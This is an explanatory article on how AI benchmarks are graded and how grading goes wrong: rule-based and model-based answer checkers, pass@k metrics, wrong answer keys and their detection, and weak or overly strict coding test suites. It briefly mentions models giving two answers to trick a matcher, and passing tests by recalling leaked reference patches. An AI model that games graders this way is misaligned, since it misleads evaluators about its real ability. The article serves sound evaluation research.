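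Recall can be far lower on problems chosen to be difficult for checkers. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) collected three models' answers to 250 mathematics problems, many with complicated answer formats that often lead checkers to reject correct answers. Three rule-based checkers had a precision of 96% to 100%, but their recall was 10%, 39% and 68%. The last two figures are for Math-Verify, run in two different ways.

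Xin's method rewrites 4,990 answer keys in ways that cannot change their meaning, so every rejection of a rewritten key is a false negative and no one has to label responses. The full audit also included changes that do alter the meaning. It used 43 kinds of change and collected 307,420 verdicts.

The four configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the equivalent rewrites, even though Xin scored each one only on the kinds of rewrite it is supposed to handle. Math-Verify's default setting accepted 79.9%, and a setting that looks for plain expressions instead of LaTeX accepted 53.8%. The two settings gave different verdicts on half of all the rewrites.

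Spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the default setting's false negatives. For example, the setting rejected a correctly written LaTeX fraction for 1/2 because a full stop followed it.

These percentages don't show how many correct answers a real test marks wrong, because models don't produce all the rewrites equally often. Without the 2,000 synthetic keys, the range is 57.5% to 88.3%. That is still wide enough that two published scores may not be comparable unless both are reported with the checker's name, version and settings.

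### Asking a language model whether the answers match

A language model can also be given the question, the key and the response, and check whether the response gives the same answer as the key. Chandak and colleagues call this *answer matching*. It is usually easier than judging a response without a key, because the model doesn't have to work out the answer itself.

On the MATH problems, even a matcher with 1.7 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, reached a π of 0.97. But the experiment used Math-Verify, a rule-based checker, as its ground truth, so this π measures only how well the matcher agrees with that checker on problems suited to rule-based checking.

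The more informative test used questions with answers in words. They came from MMLU-Pro and from GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. People graded hundreds of free responses from four leading models against the keys. The best matchers agreed with a human grader about as well as a second human did.

This result holds for questions with a single correct answer. Many multiple-choice questions, such as "Which of these is a mammal?", don't have one when the options are removed. Chandak and colleagues had to drop more than half of the questions for such reasons, and those that remained were more often about science and mathematics. On the remaining GPQA-Diamond questions, models did much worse without the options, and the ranking of some models changed. Answer matching cost no more than multiple choice, because models wrote longer responses when they could see the options.

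Aggarwal and colleagues tested matchers on more complicated answers, such as matrices and piecewise functions. From responses on which Math-Verify and o3 disagreed, they sampled 100 that only Math-Verify accepted and 100 that only o3 accepted. Two people labelled each response, and the researchers kept the 168 on which they agreed. Math-Verify judged about 6% of these correctly, and o3 about 94%. The paper mentions 13 model-based checkers but gives results for only nine, which judged about 82% to 95% correctly.

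The 6% is Math-Verify's accuracy on only the cases where the two checkers disagree. In each of these cases exactly one checker is right, so their percentages have to add up to 100. The sample leaves out the cases where they agree, which may be far more numerous, so the 6% doesn't measure Math-Verify's general accuracy.

The sample shows that Math-Verify makes both kinds of error on complicated answers. The published rates imply that it rejected 70 correct responses and accepted 88 wrong ones. Aggarwal and colleagues give examples of correct answers it failed to recognise, such as −4in when the key was −4ni, and a product that used the letter m where the key had n. Its high precision on ordinary mathematics problems therefore may not carry over to complicated answers, though the experiment can't show how common false positives are.

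The two kinds of checker can be combined. Huang and colleagues ran the rules first and used a model to check only the responses that the rules rejected. This raised recall by about 3 points and kept precision above 98%. The model can accept correct answers that the rules rejected, but it can't remove the rules' false positives and may add its own.

Even if a matcher made no errors, someone would have to decide how strict it should be. *Theoria* (2026) applied two standards to 105 answers that its own checking system had certified, all to questions from a cleaned-up version of Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult multi-subject test. Under strict matching, 96 answers (91.4%) were correct. All 105 were correct when the grader also accepted defensible answers that differed from the key because of convention, interpretation or how the answer was extracted.

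A model might also give two answers, one of them right, to try to get the matcher to accept its response. Chandak and colleagues did not test this, but models can learn such tricks in training.

Some questions are better checked without a key. If the task is to draw any network that contains a loop, a correct answer may look nothing like the stored one, but a program can easily check for the loop.

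### One attempt, the best of several, or every time

A model may answer the same question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on the next, so test designers have to decide how to score several attempts. *Pass@1* is the share of single attempts that are correct. Under *pass@k*, a question counts as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct, and under *pass^k*, only if all k are.

Suppose one model has a 90% chance of answering any question correctly, while another is always right on 90% of the questions and always wrong on the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 90%. With four independent attempts at a question, the first model has a 99.99% chance of being right at least once (pass@4) and a 0.9⁴, or about 66%, chance of being right every time (pass^4). The second model scores 90% on both.

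Pass@k is useful when something, such as a proof checker, can pick out the successful attempt. It is much less useful to someone who has four different answers and no way to tell which is right, because that person needs a model that is right every time.

Google DeepMind released a test of this kind of reliability on 24 November 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes the test's 544 prompts, which most people should find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four closely related tasks. The five best of 18 models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts, and they passed every family when one success in four was enough. When they had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and related prompts, they passed 85.8% of the families on average.

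The highest score on this stricter measure was 92.4%, which Rojas attributes to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (*An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, 2026). Across all 18 models, the gap between the two family scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points. The models could evidently do most of these tasks, but not reliably.

The failure rates are probably higher than they would be for easy questions in general, because each family started from a prompt that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong at least once in four attempts. Visual perception tasks accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

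Repeated attempts can also increase the effect of a checker's errors. On a test with four options, a model that guesses at random each time has a 68% chance of being right at least once in four attempts. If a checker accepts 5% of wrong answers, a model that is always wrong has a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts (pass@10). False negatives lower pass^k, which requires every attempt to pass. If the checker rejects 3% of correct answers, a model that never makes a mistake has only an 89% chance of passing all four attempts (pass^4).

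These calculations assume that the checker's errors are independent across attempts, but often they aren't. A checker that rejects 0.5 because the key lists 1/2 will reject it every time. Four attempts that all end in 0.5 will therefore fail just as one would, but a single attempt that ends in 1/2 is enough to succeed under pass@4.

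## When the answer key is wrong

A program that compares answers with the key perfectly still misgrades answers if the key is wrong. One question in GSM8K, a widely used test of school mathematics, concerns two neighbours who each eat four apples a day. They eat 240 apples in 30 days, but the answer in the key is 150, so every model that answers 240 is marked wrong. Whoever wrote the solution apparently assumed the second neighbour ate only one apple a day.

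### How keys go wrong

Some errors are the question writer's own. In one MMLU question, someone imports an entertainment system made in China, and the answer key says that US net exports and GDP both fall. But the purchase adds to consumption exactly what it subtracts from net exports, so GDP stays the same. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes this wrong key and others.

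It isn't always clear whether the key or the question is at fault. One item in Humanity's Last Exam concerns speculative decoding, in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. The question asks what fraction of pieces the second model accepts if both are the same model. The original answer was slightly less than 1, because chips round numbers differently in the two roles. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang et al., 2026) changed the key to exactly 1, which is correct in theory, but measurements on real hardware might still support the original answer.

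Other questions have two reasonable readings. In another GSM8K problem, James hires a carriage for four hours. The first hour is free, the second costs $15, and each hour after that is "twice the cost". If that means twice $15, James pays $75, which is the answer in the key. If the price doubles every hour, he pays $105, which is the answer 107 of 134 models gave.

Test designers often build new tests from old ones and copy the errors. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, traced the history of a calculus problem about the path of prey dropped by a hawk. The correct length is 209.1 metres. In MMLU-Pro, the problem became a ten-option question with 198.7 as the key, although 209.1 was among the options. JudgeBench, which tests whether models can pick the better of two responses, then reused the question and its key. It labels 198.7 as the better response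 and 202.7 as the worse one, although both are wrong.

Designers may also label items by a mechanical rule. RM-Bench, another test where the task is to pick the better response, pairs a good response with one that a model has inserted errors into. In the hardest version, the good response is very short and the flawed one is long and detailed. In one item, the request is for a program that finds the common elements of two lists. The response labeled good is a single sentence restating the task, while the one labeled bad contains a working program.

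Sometimes a faulty program computes the keys. Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, examined a test in which models work out tax bills. One line of the tax form tells the taxpayer to enter zero if the result is negative, but the program that produced the keys left this step out. In one case it carried forward −$1,090, so the key was a refund of $387 when the taxpayer owed $703. Restoring the step changed 27 of the 300 keys. (Faulty software tests cause similar trouble when the answer is a program.)

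### What wrong keys do to scores

Let e be the share of questions with a wrong key. Let a be the model's accuracy on the other questions, and s the share of wrong keys that its answers happen to match. Its score is then

(1 − e)a + es.

A perfect model gets every properly keyed question right (a = 1) and never matches a wrong key (s = 0), so it scores 1 − e. If 10% of the keys are wrong, it scores 90%. A weaker model that gets 97% of the properly keyed questions right and matches half of the wrong keys scores 0.9 × 0.97 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 92.3%, which ranks it above the perfect model. With these values of e and a, the weaker model ranks higher whenever s is above 27%.

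A weaker model can match a wrong key by luck, since a guess among four options has a 25% chance of matching any key. It can also make the same mistake as the question's author, or its training data may have included the test's keys. Land and Bikel found that one reward model (a model trained to score other models' responses), Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, matched 78% of the keys their method flagged as wrong, compared with 38% for similar models. On a test where 10% of the keys are wrong, that difference alone would add four points to its score. The model ranks high on the leaderboard of one of the tests they audited. Overlap between its training data and the tests would explain the high match rate, but the data are not public, so Land and Bikel could not check.

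When most models answer nearly every question correctly, even a few errors in the answer key can change their ranking. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) cites GSM8K, where about 5% of the questions were invalid. Revising the benchmark moved DeepSeek-R1 from third-to-last place to second.

### What audits have found

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions. For HLE-Verified, published in February 2026, outside experts judged each question, answer and explanation, and strong models attempted each question eight times. In-house reviewers then decided which items were sound. Only 668 passed unchanged. Two independent expert teams proposed repairs for the flawed items, and 1,143 of these passed a second check. The reviewers could not settle the remaining 689. Some items had errors only in the explanation, which doesn't affect scores, so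 these counts don't show that most of the keys were wrong.

Zhai and colleagues report that the corrections raised scores by an average of 7 to 10 points. DeepSeek-V3.2 gained the most, 11.5 points. On the items whose question or answer had changed, accuracy rose from 8–20% to 43–52%. The models' ranking on the full test stayed the same, apart from a broken tie, but some gaps narrowed. GPT-5.2 went from 7.1 points behind Gemini 3 Pro to 4.9.

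Removing errors may not explain all of the gain. The reviewers saw the models' answers while checking and repairing items, which may have shifted the new keys towards those answers. Rewording a question can also make it easier. The audit comes from Alibaba, whose Qwen models were among those tested, but Qwen3-Max gained 8.2 points, slightly less than the average, so there is no sign that the corrections favoured it.

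Epoch AI's FrontierMath test consists of problems that take a specialist hours or days to solve. After a second review of a random sample, Epoch AI estimated that about 1 in 20 problems contained errors. In May 2026, it reported on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. If all those flags were valid and no correct answer could match the answer keys for the flagged problems, a perfect model would have scored only about 67%.

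The corrected version came out in June, after human review. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350. The 5% and 42% figures may not cover exactly the same kinds of errors, since an error can be worth correcting without being fatal. Still, the difference is so large that the earlier expert reviews probably missed most of the errors.

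MedCalc-Bench asks models to compute medical risk scores from patient notes. Its makers had GPT-4 extract the relevant facts from each note and used scripts to calculate the answer key. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of errors in the benchmark. GPT-4 seems to have confused haemoglobin with albumin, one script counted the same value twice, and one question asked for a correction for high blood sugar in a patient whose blood sugar was low.

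Ye and colleagues first had five runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro check each answer key. At least four of the five runs flagged the key for 26.6% of the 1,047 test questions. Five new runs then computed each answer without seeing the key. For 887 questions, these runs mostly agreed on an answer or agreed that the note didn't contain enough information for one. Their results contradicted enough of the original keys to imply that at least 27% of all the test questions had a wrong key or no computable answer.

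Physicians then worked out 50 of the most disputed cases, mostly without seeing either key. Each case went to one physician, and a difference of one point on a small whole-number score still counted as agreement. The physicians agreed with 37 of the new keys and 10 of the original ones. Because these cases had the largest disagreements, the figures don't give the error rate of either full set.

Marking four leading models with the original keys instead of the new ones lowered their scores by 16 to 23 points. However, Gemini produced nearly all of the new keys, and the physicians disagreed with 13 of the 50 they checked. Some of the difference may therefore come from models that misread the notes in the same way as Gemini. (Developers also reuse such keys as training rewards, which spreads the errors further.)

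### Finding the bad items

Experts rarely have time to recheck every key, so auditors look for the most suspicious items first. The simplest sign is that strong models agree on an answer that differs from the key. Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder tested this on 5,406 MMLU questions in a December 2026 preprint, using twelve models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. As EconoTimes reports, all twelve gave the same answer against the key on 69 questions. The key was wrong on 63 of these, and the other six remained unresolved. The models' shared answer was correct on 61 of the 63. Of the remaining two questions, one had no fully correct option, and experts chose a different option for the other.

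So at least 91% of the flagged keys were wrong, but the method missed many other wrong keys. In an earlier review, described in *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), experts rechecked 5,700 questions to produce MMLU-Redux. The review estimated that 6.49% of MMLU questions contain errors, and found errors in 57% of the virology questions it analysed. Yue and Vance's questions included 85 whose keys the review had corrected. All twelve models agreed against only 34 of those keys, so the method missed 60% of the known errors.

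A looser rule flags more items but raises more false alarms. In *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical questions, Claude Opus 5.5 audited the answer keys for 612 questions without seeing any model's answer. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the key, re-examined every flag. Of the 94 questions that all twelve tested models had missed and on which at least eight chose the same option, 59 (63%) were still flagged after the second review.

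After the full audit, 125 questions remained flagged. The auditor judged the answer key plainly wrong for only 22 of them and outdated for three. The other 100 were ambiguous or had another equally good answer. Removing all 125 raised every model's accuracy by two to three points and left the ranking almost unchanged.

Land and Bikel used *item response theory*, which psychologists developed for analysing human exams. It estimates an ability θ for each model and describes each question by a curve for the chance that a model matches the key:

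P = c + (d − c) σ(a(θ − b)).

Here σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, b is the question's difficulty, and a now measures how sharply the question separates weak models from strong ones. The weakest models match the key with probability c and the strongest with probability d. On a sound question, d is close to 1. When the key is wrong, stronger models match it less often because they find the correct answer, while weak models sometimes match the key by chance.

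For each question, Land and Bikel fitted one curve with d fixed at 1 and another with d fixed at 0, which makes the second curve fall to zero as ability rises. They flagged the question if the second curve fitted better. Using answers from 114 models, they flagged 874 of about 19,000 questions. After reading arguments for and against each key, GPT-5.4 judged 81% of the flagged keys to be wrong or a matter of taste, compared with 3% of the unflagged ones. Excluding matters of taste, 95% of the 200 most suspicious keys were wrong.

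Those figures depend on GPT-5.4's judgement, though Land and Bikel also read the items with the strongest signal themselves. A much simpler method, counting how many of the ten best models reject the key, reached 91.5% on the same measure. The curve-fitting also needs many models. Of the 100 keys it ranked as most suspicious, 98% were wrong when it used all 114 models, 90% when it used 29 and 71% when it used seven.

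A sound question can produce the same falling curve if weak models guess and strong models all choose the same tempting wrong option. Six GPQA-Diamond questions had falling curves. Land and Bikel did not independently check the answer keys for these questions. They counted all six as false alarms because experts had written and validated the test.

Truong and colleagues used correlations between questions to look for flawed ones. Models that answer one question correctly should tend to do well on the others, so a question that breaks this pattern is suspicious. Experts reviewed the 50 most suspicious questions in each of nine tests and found flaws in up to 84% of them. An earlier revision of GSM8K had identified 88 flawed questions, and none of the team's three statistical signals flagged all 88.

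Many of the flaws were in the marking program. For one GSM8K question, it accepted $7 but rejected $7.00. People who inspected the first 100 GSM8K questions found about 30 invalid ones. Marking was the problem in 28 of these, so correcting the answer keys alone would have left most of the errors in place.

### Errors that models share

All these methods look for conflicts between the models and the key, so they miss any mistake that the models and the key share. Land and Bikel had to leave 1,685 questions out of their curve-fitting because every general-purpose model gave the same answer. They examined the 27 on which all the models disagreed with the key, and judged 22 of the keys to be wrong. On nearly all the others the models agreed with the key, so their answers could not reveal an error in it.

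Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often two models accept the same false statement. If they do so separately at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the rate at which both accept it is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false statements. If their errors were independent, both would accept 4% of them. If their errors had a correlation of 0.25, the average that Gorbett and colleagues measured for the written answers of the models they tested, both would accept 8%.

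Choosing models from different developers helps less than one might expect. Gorbett and colleagues read models' judgements using small classifiers trained on the models' internal activations. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. Each model's accuracy also mattered. Using three companies' models, as Yue and Vance did, therefore gives only limited protection. Five runs of the same model, as in the MedCalc-Bench audit, give even less, because all five may misread a scoring rule in the same way.

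Contradictions can reveal some errors without anyone knowing the right answer. If a model accepts both "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", it must be wrong about one of them. Contradictions can also reveal errors in an answer key. Xiao and Cai found 60 groups of items with identical inputs but different labels in PolicyGuardBench, a test of whether an AI agent broke a rule. A model that always gives the same answer to the same input must disagree with at least 61 of those labels. But this method can't find errors that are consistent across a model's answers or the key's labels.

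### Who corrects the key?

Experts can usually settle a dispute over an answer key if they can recognise the correct answer when they see it. When Epoch AI revised FrontierMath, the AI-assisted review flagged errors that expert mathematicians had missed, and people then checked what it had flagged. This fits Christiano's argument that a hidden flaw is easier to confirm than to find.

Corrections that start from such disputes are one-sided, because people have a reason to recheck a key when a strong model disagrees with it, but not when the model's answer matches. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 keys are wrong, and that a model answers 40 of those questions correctly and repeats the key's mistake on the other ten. Reviewing only the disagreements adds 40 marks to the model's score but leaves in place ten unearned ones. Auditors can reduce this bias by also rechecking a random sample of matching answers.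 The medical audit in *From Small to Large* included 60 questions that all twelve models had answered according to the key, and found no faults in them. But the auditor was also a language model and could have made the same mistakes as the others.

The 689 unsettled items in Humanity's Last Exam are harder to deal with. Dropping them may remove some of the most difficult questions, and keeping the old keys may penalise correct answers. Adopting the answer that the strongest models agree on would make these items a test of agreement with today's models, so a later model that found a mistake in the shared answer would lose marks.

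## Running code against tests

A checker runs the model's program on chosen inputs and compares each result with an expected value. Comparing the program's text with a stored solution would reject most correct answers, because two correct programs may have no line in common. An input together with its expected value is a *test*, and a collection of tests is a *test suite*. The expected values are an answer key and can be wrong for the same reasons as any other.

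SWE-bench (2023) uses this method to grade changes to existing software. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the procedure. Each task comes from one of 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model receives a description of a bug or missing feature and the project's code from before the developers addressed it. It then writes a *patch*, a set of changes to that code. The developers' own patch is the reference solution.

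The model never sees the tests. Some fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix, so they check whether the patch solves the problem. Others, called regression tests, pass on the old code and should still pass afterwards, so they check whether the patch broke something that used to work. A patch counts as correct only if it passes every test.

### One small function

Suppose someone asks for a function that takes a list of numbers and returns each distinct number once. A model writes this:

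```python
def distinct(numbers):
    result = []
    for n in numbers:
        if not result or n != result[-1]:
            result.append(n)
    return result
```

The `distinct` function compares each number only with the last one it kept, so it misses duplicates that aren't next to each other. For example, it returns [1, 2, 1] unchanged. But the function still passes a test suite whose only test is `distinct([1, 1, 2]) == [1, 2]`.

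Another model writes a correct version, which happens to return the numbers in ascending order:

```python
def distinct(numbers):
    return sorted(set(numbers))
```

This version returns [1, 3], so a suite with the test `distinct([3, 3, 1]) == [3, 1]` rejects it. The request didn't specify an order, but whoever wrote the test assumed the numbers would stay in their original order. A suite containing both tests would accept the wrong function and reject the right one.

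More tests make it harder for a wrong program to pass, but they still check only a sample of its behaviour. A function of two 32-bit whole numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion per second would take almost 600 years. If a program is wrong on a share q of its inputs, and a tester picks k inputs at random, the program passes every test with probability (1 − q)ᵏ. A program wrong on 1% of inputs has a 37% chance of passing 100 random tests. Programmers do better than random testing by choosing inputs likely to cause trouble, such as an empty list, but they can still miss some. Showing that a program is correct on every input usually takes a proof.

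Programmers often judge a test suite by its *coverage*, the share of the program's lines that the tests run. Low coverage is a warning, because a test can't find an error in code it never runs. But a test can run every line and still miss an error, as the test on [1, 1, 2] does with the wrong `distinct` function.

Early benchmarks for AI-written code used few tests per problem. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compares MBPP, a set of short Python problems with three tests each, to an extended version with about a hundred per problem. Gupta and Joshi report that the original suites accepted 15.3% of the programs that the extended ones rejected. Inspection showed that only about half of these programs were wrong, so some of the extra tests were too strict. On HumanEval, a similar set of problems, using 80 times as many tests lowered pass@k by up to 19% to 29%, depending on k.

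### The SWE-bench audits

SWE-bench took its tests from the projects it drew on. This took little effort, but the projects' developers had written those tests to check their own patches, not every patch that might solve the problem. In August 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks chosen after the review by 93 developers mentioned earlier, in which three developers independently examined each task.

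By February 2026 progress had slowed, and the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the tests caused the remaining failures, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The reviewers found that 59.4% of the audited tasks had faults in the tests or the description that made the tasks extremely difficult or impossible to solve.

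OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and found that 82 of them (59.4%) were faulty. At least about 16% of the full set was therefore faulty, even if the other 362 tasks were all sound. The 59.4% doesn't apply to the full set, because OpenAI selected tasks that a strong model often failed, and faulty tests are one reason for failing. If 59.4% of all 500 tasks had been close to impossible, models could hardly have scored much above 41%.

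In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests enforced details that a correct patch didn't need. For example, the tests for one task on pylint, a tool that checks Python code, import a function called `get_annotation`. That name isn't in the task description, so a patch that solves the problem but gives the function another name fails with an import error. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that weren't in the description. In one case, the developers of SymPy, an algebra library, had fixed three problems in one patch. The task describes one of them, but the tests check all three. Another 5.1% of tasks had other faults.

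A model can pass such tests if its training data included the developers' patch. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't call for. In its reasoning, the model noted that Django, a web framework, might have added this parameter around version 4.1. Overly strict tests can therefore favor models that have seen the answers. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer set of longer tasks.

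OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit that followed. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways:

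- AI agents investigated each task several times, with access to the project's code and the ability to run the tests. A researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
- Five experienced engineers examined each task, forming their own view before they consulted the automated analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

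OpenAI's overall estimate was about 30%. This is a share of the whole benchmark, unlike the 59.4%, but it doesn't count any faults in the 445 tasks that the filter didn't flag.

If no model could pass the broken tasks, the highest possible score would be 72.6% by the agents' count and 65.9% by the engineers'. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed at least 56 of the 200 tasks on the agents' list and at least 105 of the 249 on the engineers'. It may have guessed or remembered the hidden details in some of these tasks, while others had tests that even an incomplete patch could pass.

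### Wrong patches that pass

The February audit started with tasks that a model often failed, so it was likely to find mainly tests that were too strict. Researchers who start with patches that passed find tests that are too lenient.

In *SWE-ABS*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) collected 11,041 patches by the 30 leading agents on SWE-bench Verified, all of which had passed the original tests. They had GPT-5 strengthen those tests in two stages. It first wrote tests for the code affected by the reference patch, including lines that no test had run, and loosened any tests that depended on that patch's details. It then wrote *mutants*, deliberately faulty variants of the reference patch that still pass the original tests. Whenever a mutant also passed the new tests, GPT-5 wrote another test to catch it.

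One mutant came from a task about reading data files regardless of upper or lower case. It recognised "NO" and "no" as marks for missing data, but not "No". None of the original tests included "No", so the mutant passed.

The strengthened suites rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches, or 19.78%. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth. On one Django task, 25 of the rejected patches handed a database password to another program without converting it to text. This works for a password like "secret", the only kind in the original tests, but fails if the password is a number.

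Improving coverage contributed little. GPT-5's initial tests caught at least one previously accepted patch on 190 of the 500 tasks. Adding tests for lines that had not run raised that number to 198, and adding the mutants raised it to 251.

Some of the new tests were wrong too. Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks by hand and found overly strict new tests in 53 of them. In one case, the reference patch happened to shorten some text to 42 characters, so a new test rejected any patch with longer output. The 19.78% figure already includes corrections to these tests. Without the 53 tasks, the suites rejected 1,683 patches, or about 15%.

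In *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent writes tests after seeing each patch. It lists the requirements in the request, looks for one that the patch might violate, and writes a test for it. The test counts only if the reference solution passes it and the patch fails it. A second agent then judges, without relying on the reference solution, whether the request calls for the tested behaviour. This method rejected 34.4% of 4,487 passing attempts on five benchmarks, including 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified, 29.2% on SWE-Bench Pro and 43.5% on DeepSWE. Engineers had written DeepSWE's tests by hand to avoid the weaknesses of inherited tests.

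The 7.6% is well below the 19.78% in *SWE-ABS*, perhaps partly because the patches came from different models. Yao and colleagues also argue that tests based on a reference patch penalize choices that the request leaves open. But their figures depend on GPT-5.5's interpretation of each request, and estimates for DeepSWE differ greatly. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) reports a model-based review that judged only 12 of 1,344 passing DeepSWE patches (less than 1%) to be wrong. There is strong evidence that some accepted patches are wrong, but their share is still very uncertain.

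### Too strict and too lenient at once

The day after OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, an independent auditor published a review of 100 randomly chosen tasks from it and urged people not to switch to it. The most common fault was tests that were too lenient. One task asked for a way to register on a forum with an invitation and no email address, but both of its tests supplied an email address. In OpenAI's later audit, the engineers chose weak test coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents chose it in 4.1%.

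A good suite checks everything the request requires and nothing else. The tests in these benchmarks reflect what the developers had in mind when they wrote their patch, which only partly overlaps with the request. A suite is too lenient if it misses a requirement and too strict if it adds one. It can easily be both, like the two tests for `distinct`.

Some tests require the wrong behavior. SWE-Bench Pro copied one from a project whose "is not one of" operator was faulty at the time. The number 3 is not in the list 5, 3.14159, 4, so the operator should return true, but the test requires false. A correct patch therefore fails and one that reproduces the fault passes, which makes the checker's J negative on this task.

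Wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected patches can cancel out in a score, so fixing only one kind of error can make the score less accurate. If a model solves 80% of the tasks, and the tests reject 10% of correct patches and accept 40% of wrong ones, the measured score is also 80%. If the tests stopped accepting wrong patches but still rejected 10% of correct ones, the score would fall to 72%. The top agent's 62.2% in *SWE-ABS* may be too low for the same reason. Yu and colleagues retested only patches that had passed, so any correct patch that the original tests had rejected still counts as a failure.

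### Tests written by models

Developers increasingly have models write tests, because writing them by hand is slow. A model can easily propose an input, but *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025), a review of 178 publications, calls working out the correct result a central remaining challenge. One shortcut is to run the program and record its output as the expected result, but *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) points out that any bug in the program then becomes part of the test. Coverage, which measures how much of the code the tests run, doesn't reveal wrong expected results either, because the code runs before the test compares the result. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026) found that 72.1% of 14,320 model-written tests were usable, while 623 failed because of a wrong expected result.

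*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) tested open models on writing test suites for short functions from HumanEval and MBPP. The suites accepted only 19% to 42% of the correct programs, because the models invented requirements that weren't in the task. The same models were much better at judging whether a given program was correct. The models wrote each suite in one pass, without reasoning first. When stronger models could reason before writing, the gap between judging programs and writing tests shrank for Claude Opus but not for GPT-5.1.

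One remedy is to run each suite on a program known to be correct and discard the suite if it rejects that program. This cut the false negative rate from between 58% and 92% to 5% or less, but only 5% to 39% of the suites passed. Chen and colleagues saved many of the others by keeping the model's inputs and replacing each wrong expected value with a reference program's output. This produced 3.3 to 10.6 times as many usable suites, which still caught at least 94% of wrong programs. The models were evidently good at choosing inputs that expose errors but bad at working out the correct outputs.

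The remedy requires a correct reference program, which test designers usually have but someone who wants new software doesn't. The reference program can also make the tests too strict again. If it keeps numbers in their original order, the sorted version of `distinct` will again fail a test based on its output for [3, 3, 1].

Tests can be too lenient even when the reference program is correct. LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, uses models to generate tests from correct solutions. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) took model-written programs that had passed these tests and submitted them to LeetCode, a programming practice site with its own tests. There, 20% of the programs for medium problems and 40% of those for hard ones failed.

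Strict tests are less of a problem when the task is to copy a program's behaviour, because the program's arbitrary choices are part of what has to be copied. In ProgramBench, which Meta released in May 2026, an AI agent gets a program that it can run but not read, and has to write one that behaves the same way. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* explains that another agent wrote the tests, and each test had to pass on the original program and fail on a dummy.

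Newer models still write checkers that reject a lot of correct work. *VerifierBench* (2026) had models write programs that check the work of AI agents, and ran them on 1,566 correct cases. GPT-6 Astra's checkers accepted 1,012, rejected 545, and gave no verdict on the other nine. Claude Opus 4.8's checkers rejected 480, and Kimi K3's rejected 354. Some checkers rejected every case they received, correct or not.

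Repairing an existing suite is also difficult. In Rajan's experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote tests to catch particular wrong patches, and 61.9% of them rejected the reference patch as well. Rajan also cites SWEPatchTest, a study in which only 9.21% of model-written suites both accepted the correct patches and rejected the incorrect ones. (Faulty tests do further damage when developers use them as training rewards.)

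### What better suites cost

Yu and colleagues spent about $2.50 per task on model use, or $1,250 in total, to strengthen the SWE-bench Verified test suites. The new tests caught wrong patches on about half of the tasks, so each improved suite cost $4.98. UTBoost, an earlier method, cost $1.60 per task but improved only ten suites, at $80 each. These figures don't include the work of the people who inspected all 500 tasks for overly strict tests.

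Writing tests for each patch costs more, and the cost recurs with every new model. Based on Yao and colleagues' figures, the total for three of their benchmarks was about $26,000, or roughly $9 per passing attempt. They also tried a cheaper version, which closely examines a few attempts at each task and runs the resulting tests on all the others. It cost $4,037 and caught 72.4% of the attempts that the full method had rejected, but about half of its rejections were attempts that the full method had accepted.

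Checking and repairing coding benchmarks still takes human work. OpenAI's second audit required 1,430 individual reviews, five for each of the 286 flagged tasks. According to Rajan, the maintainers of SWE-Bench Pro later repaired or retired 480 of its 731 tasks for a second version, which took engineers 404 hours, or about 50 minutes per task.

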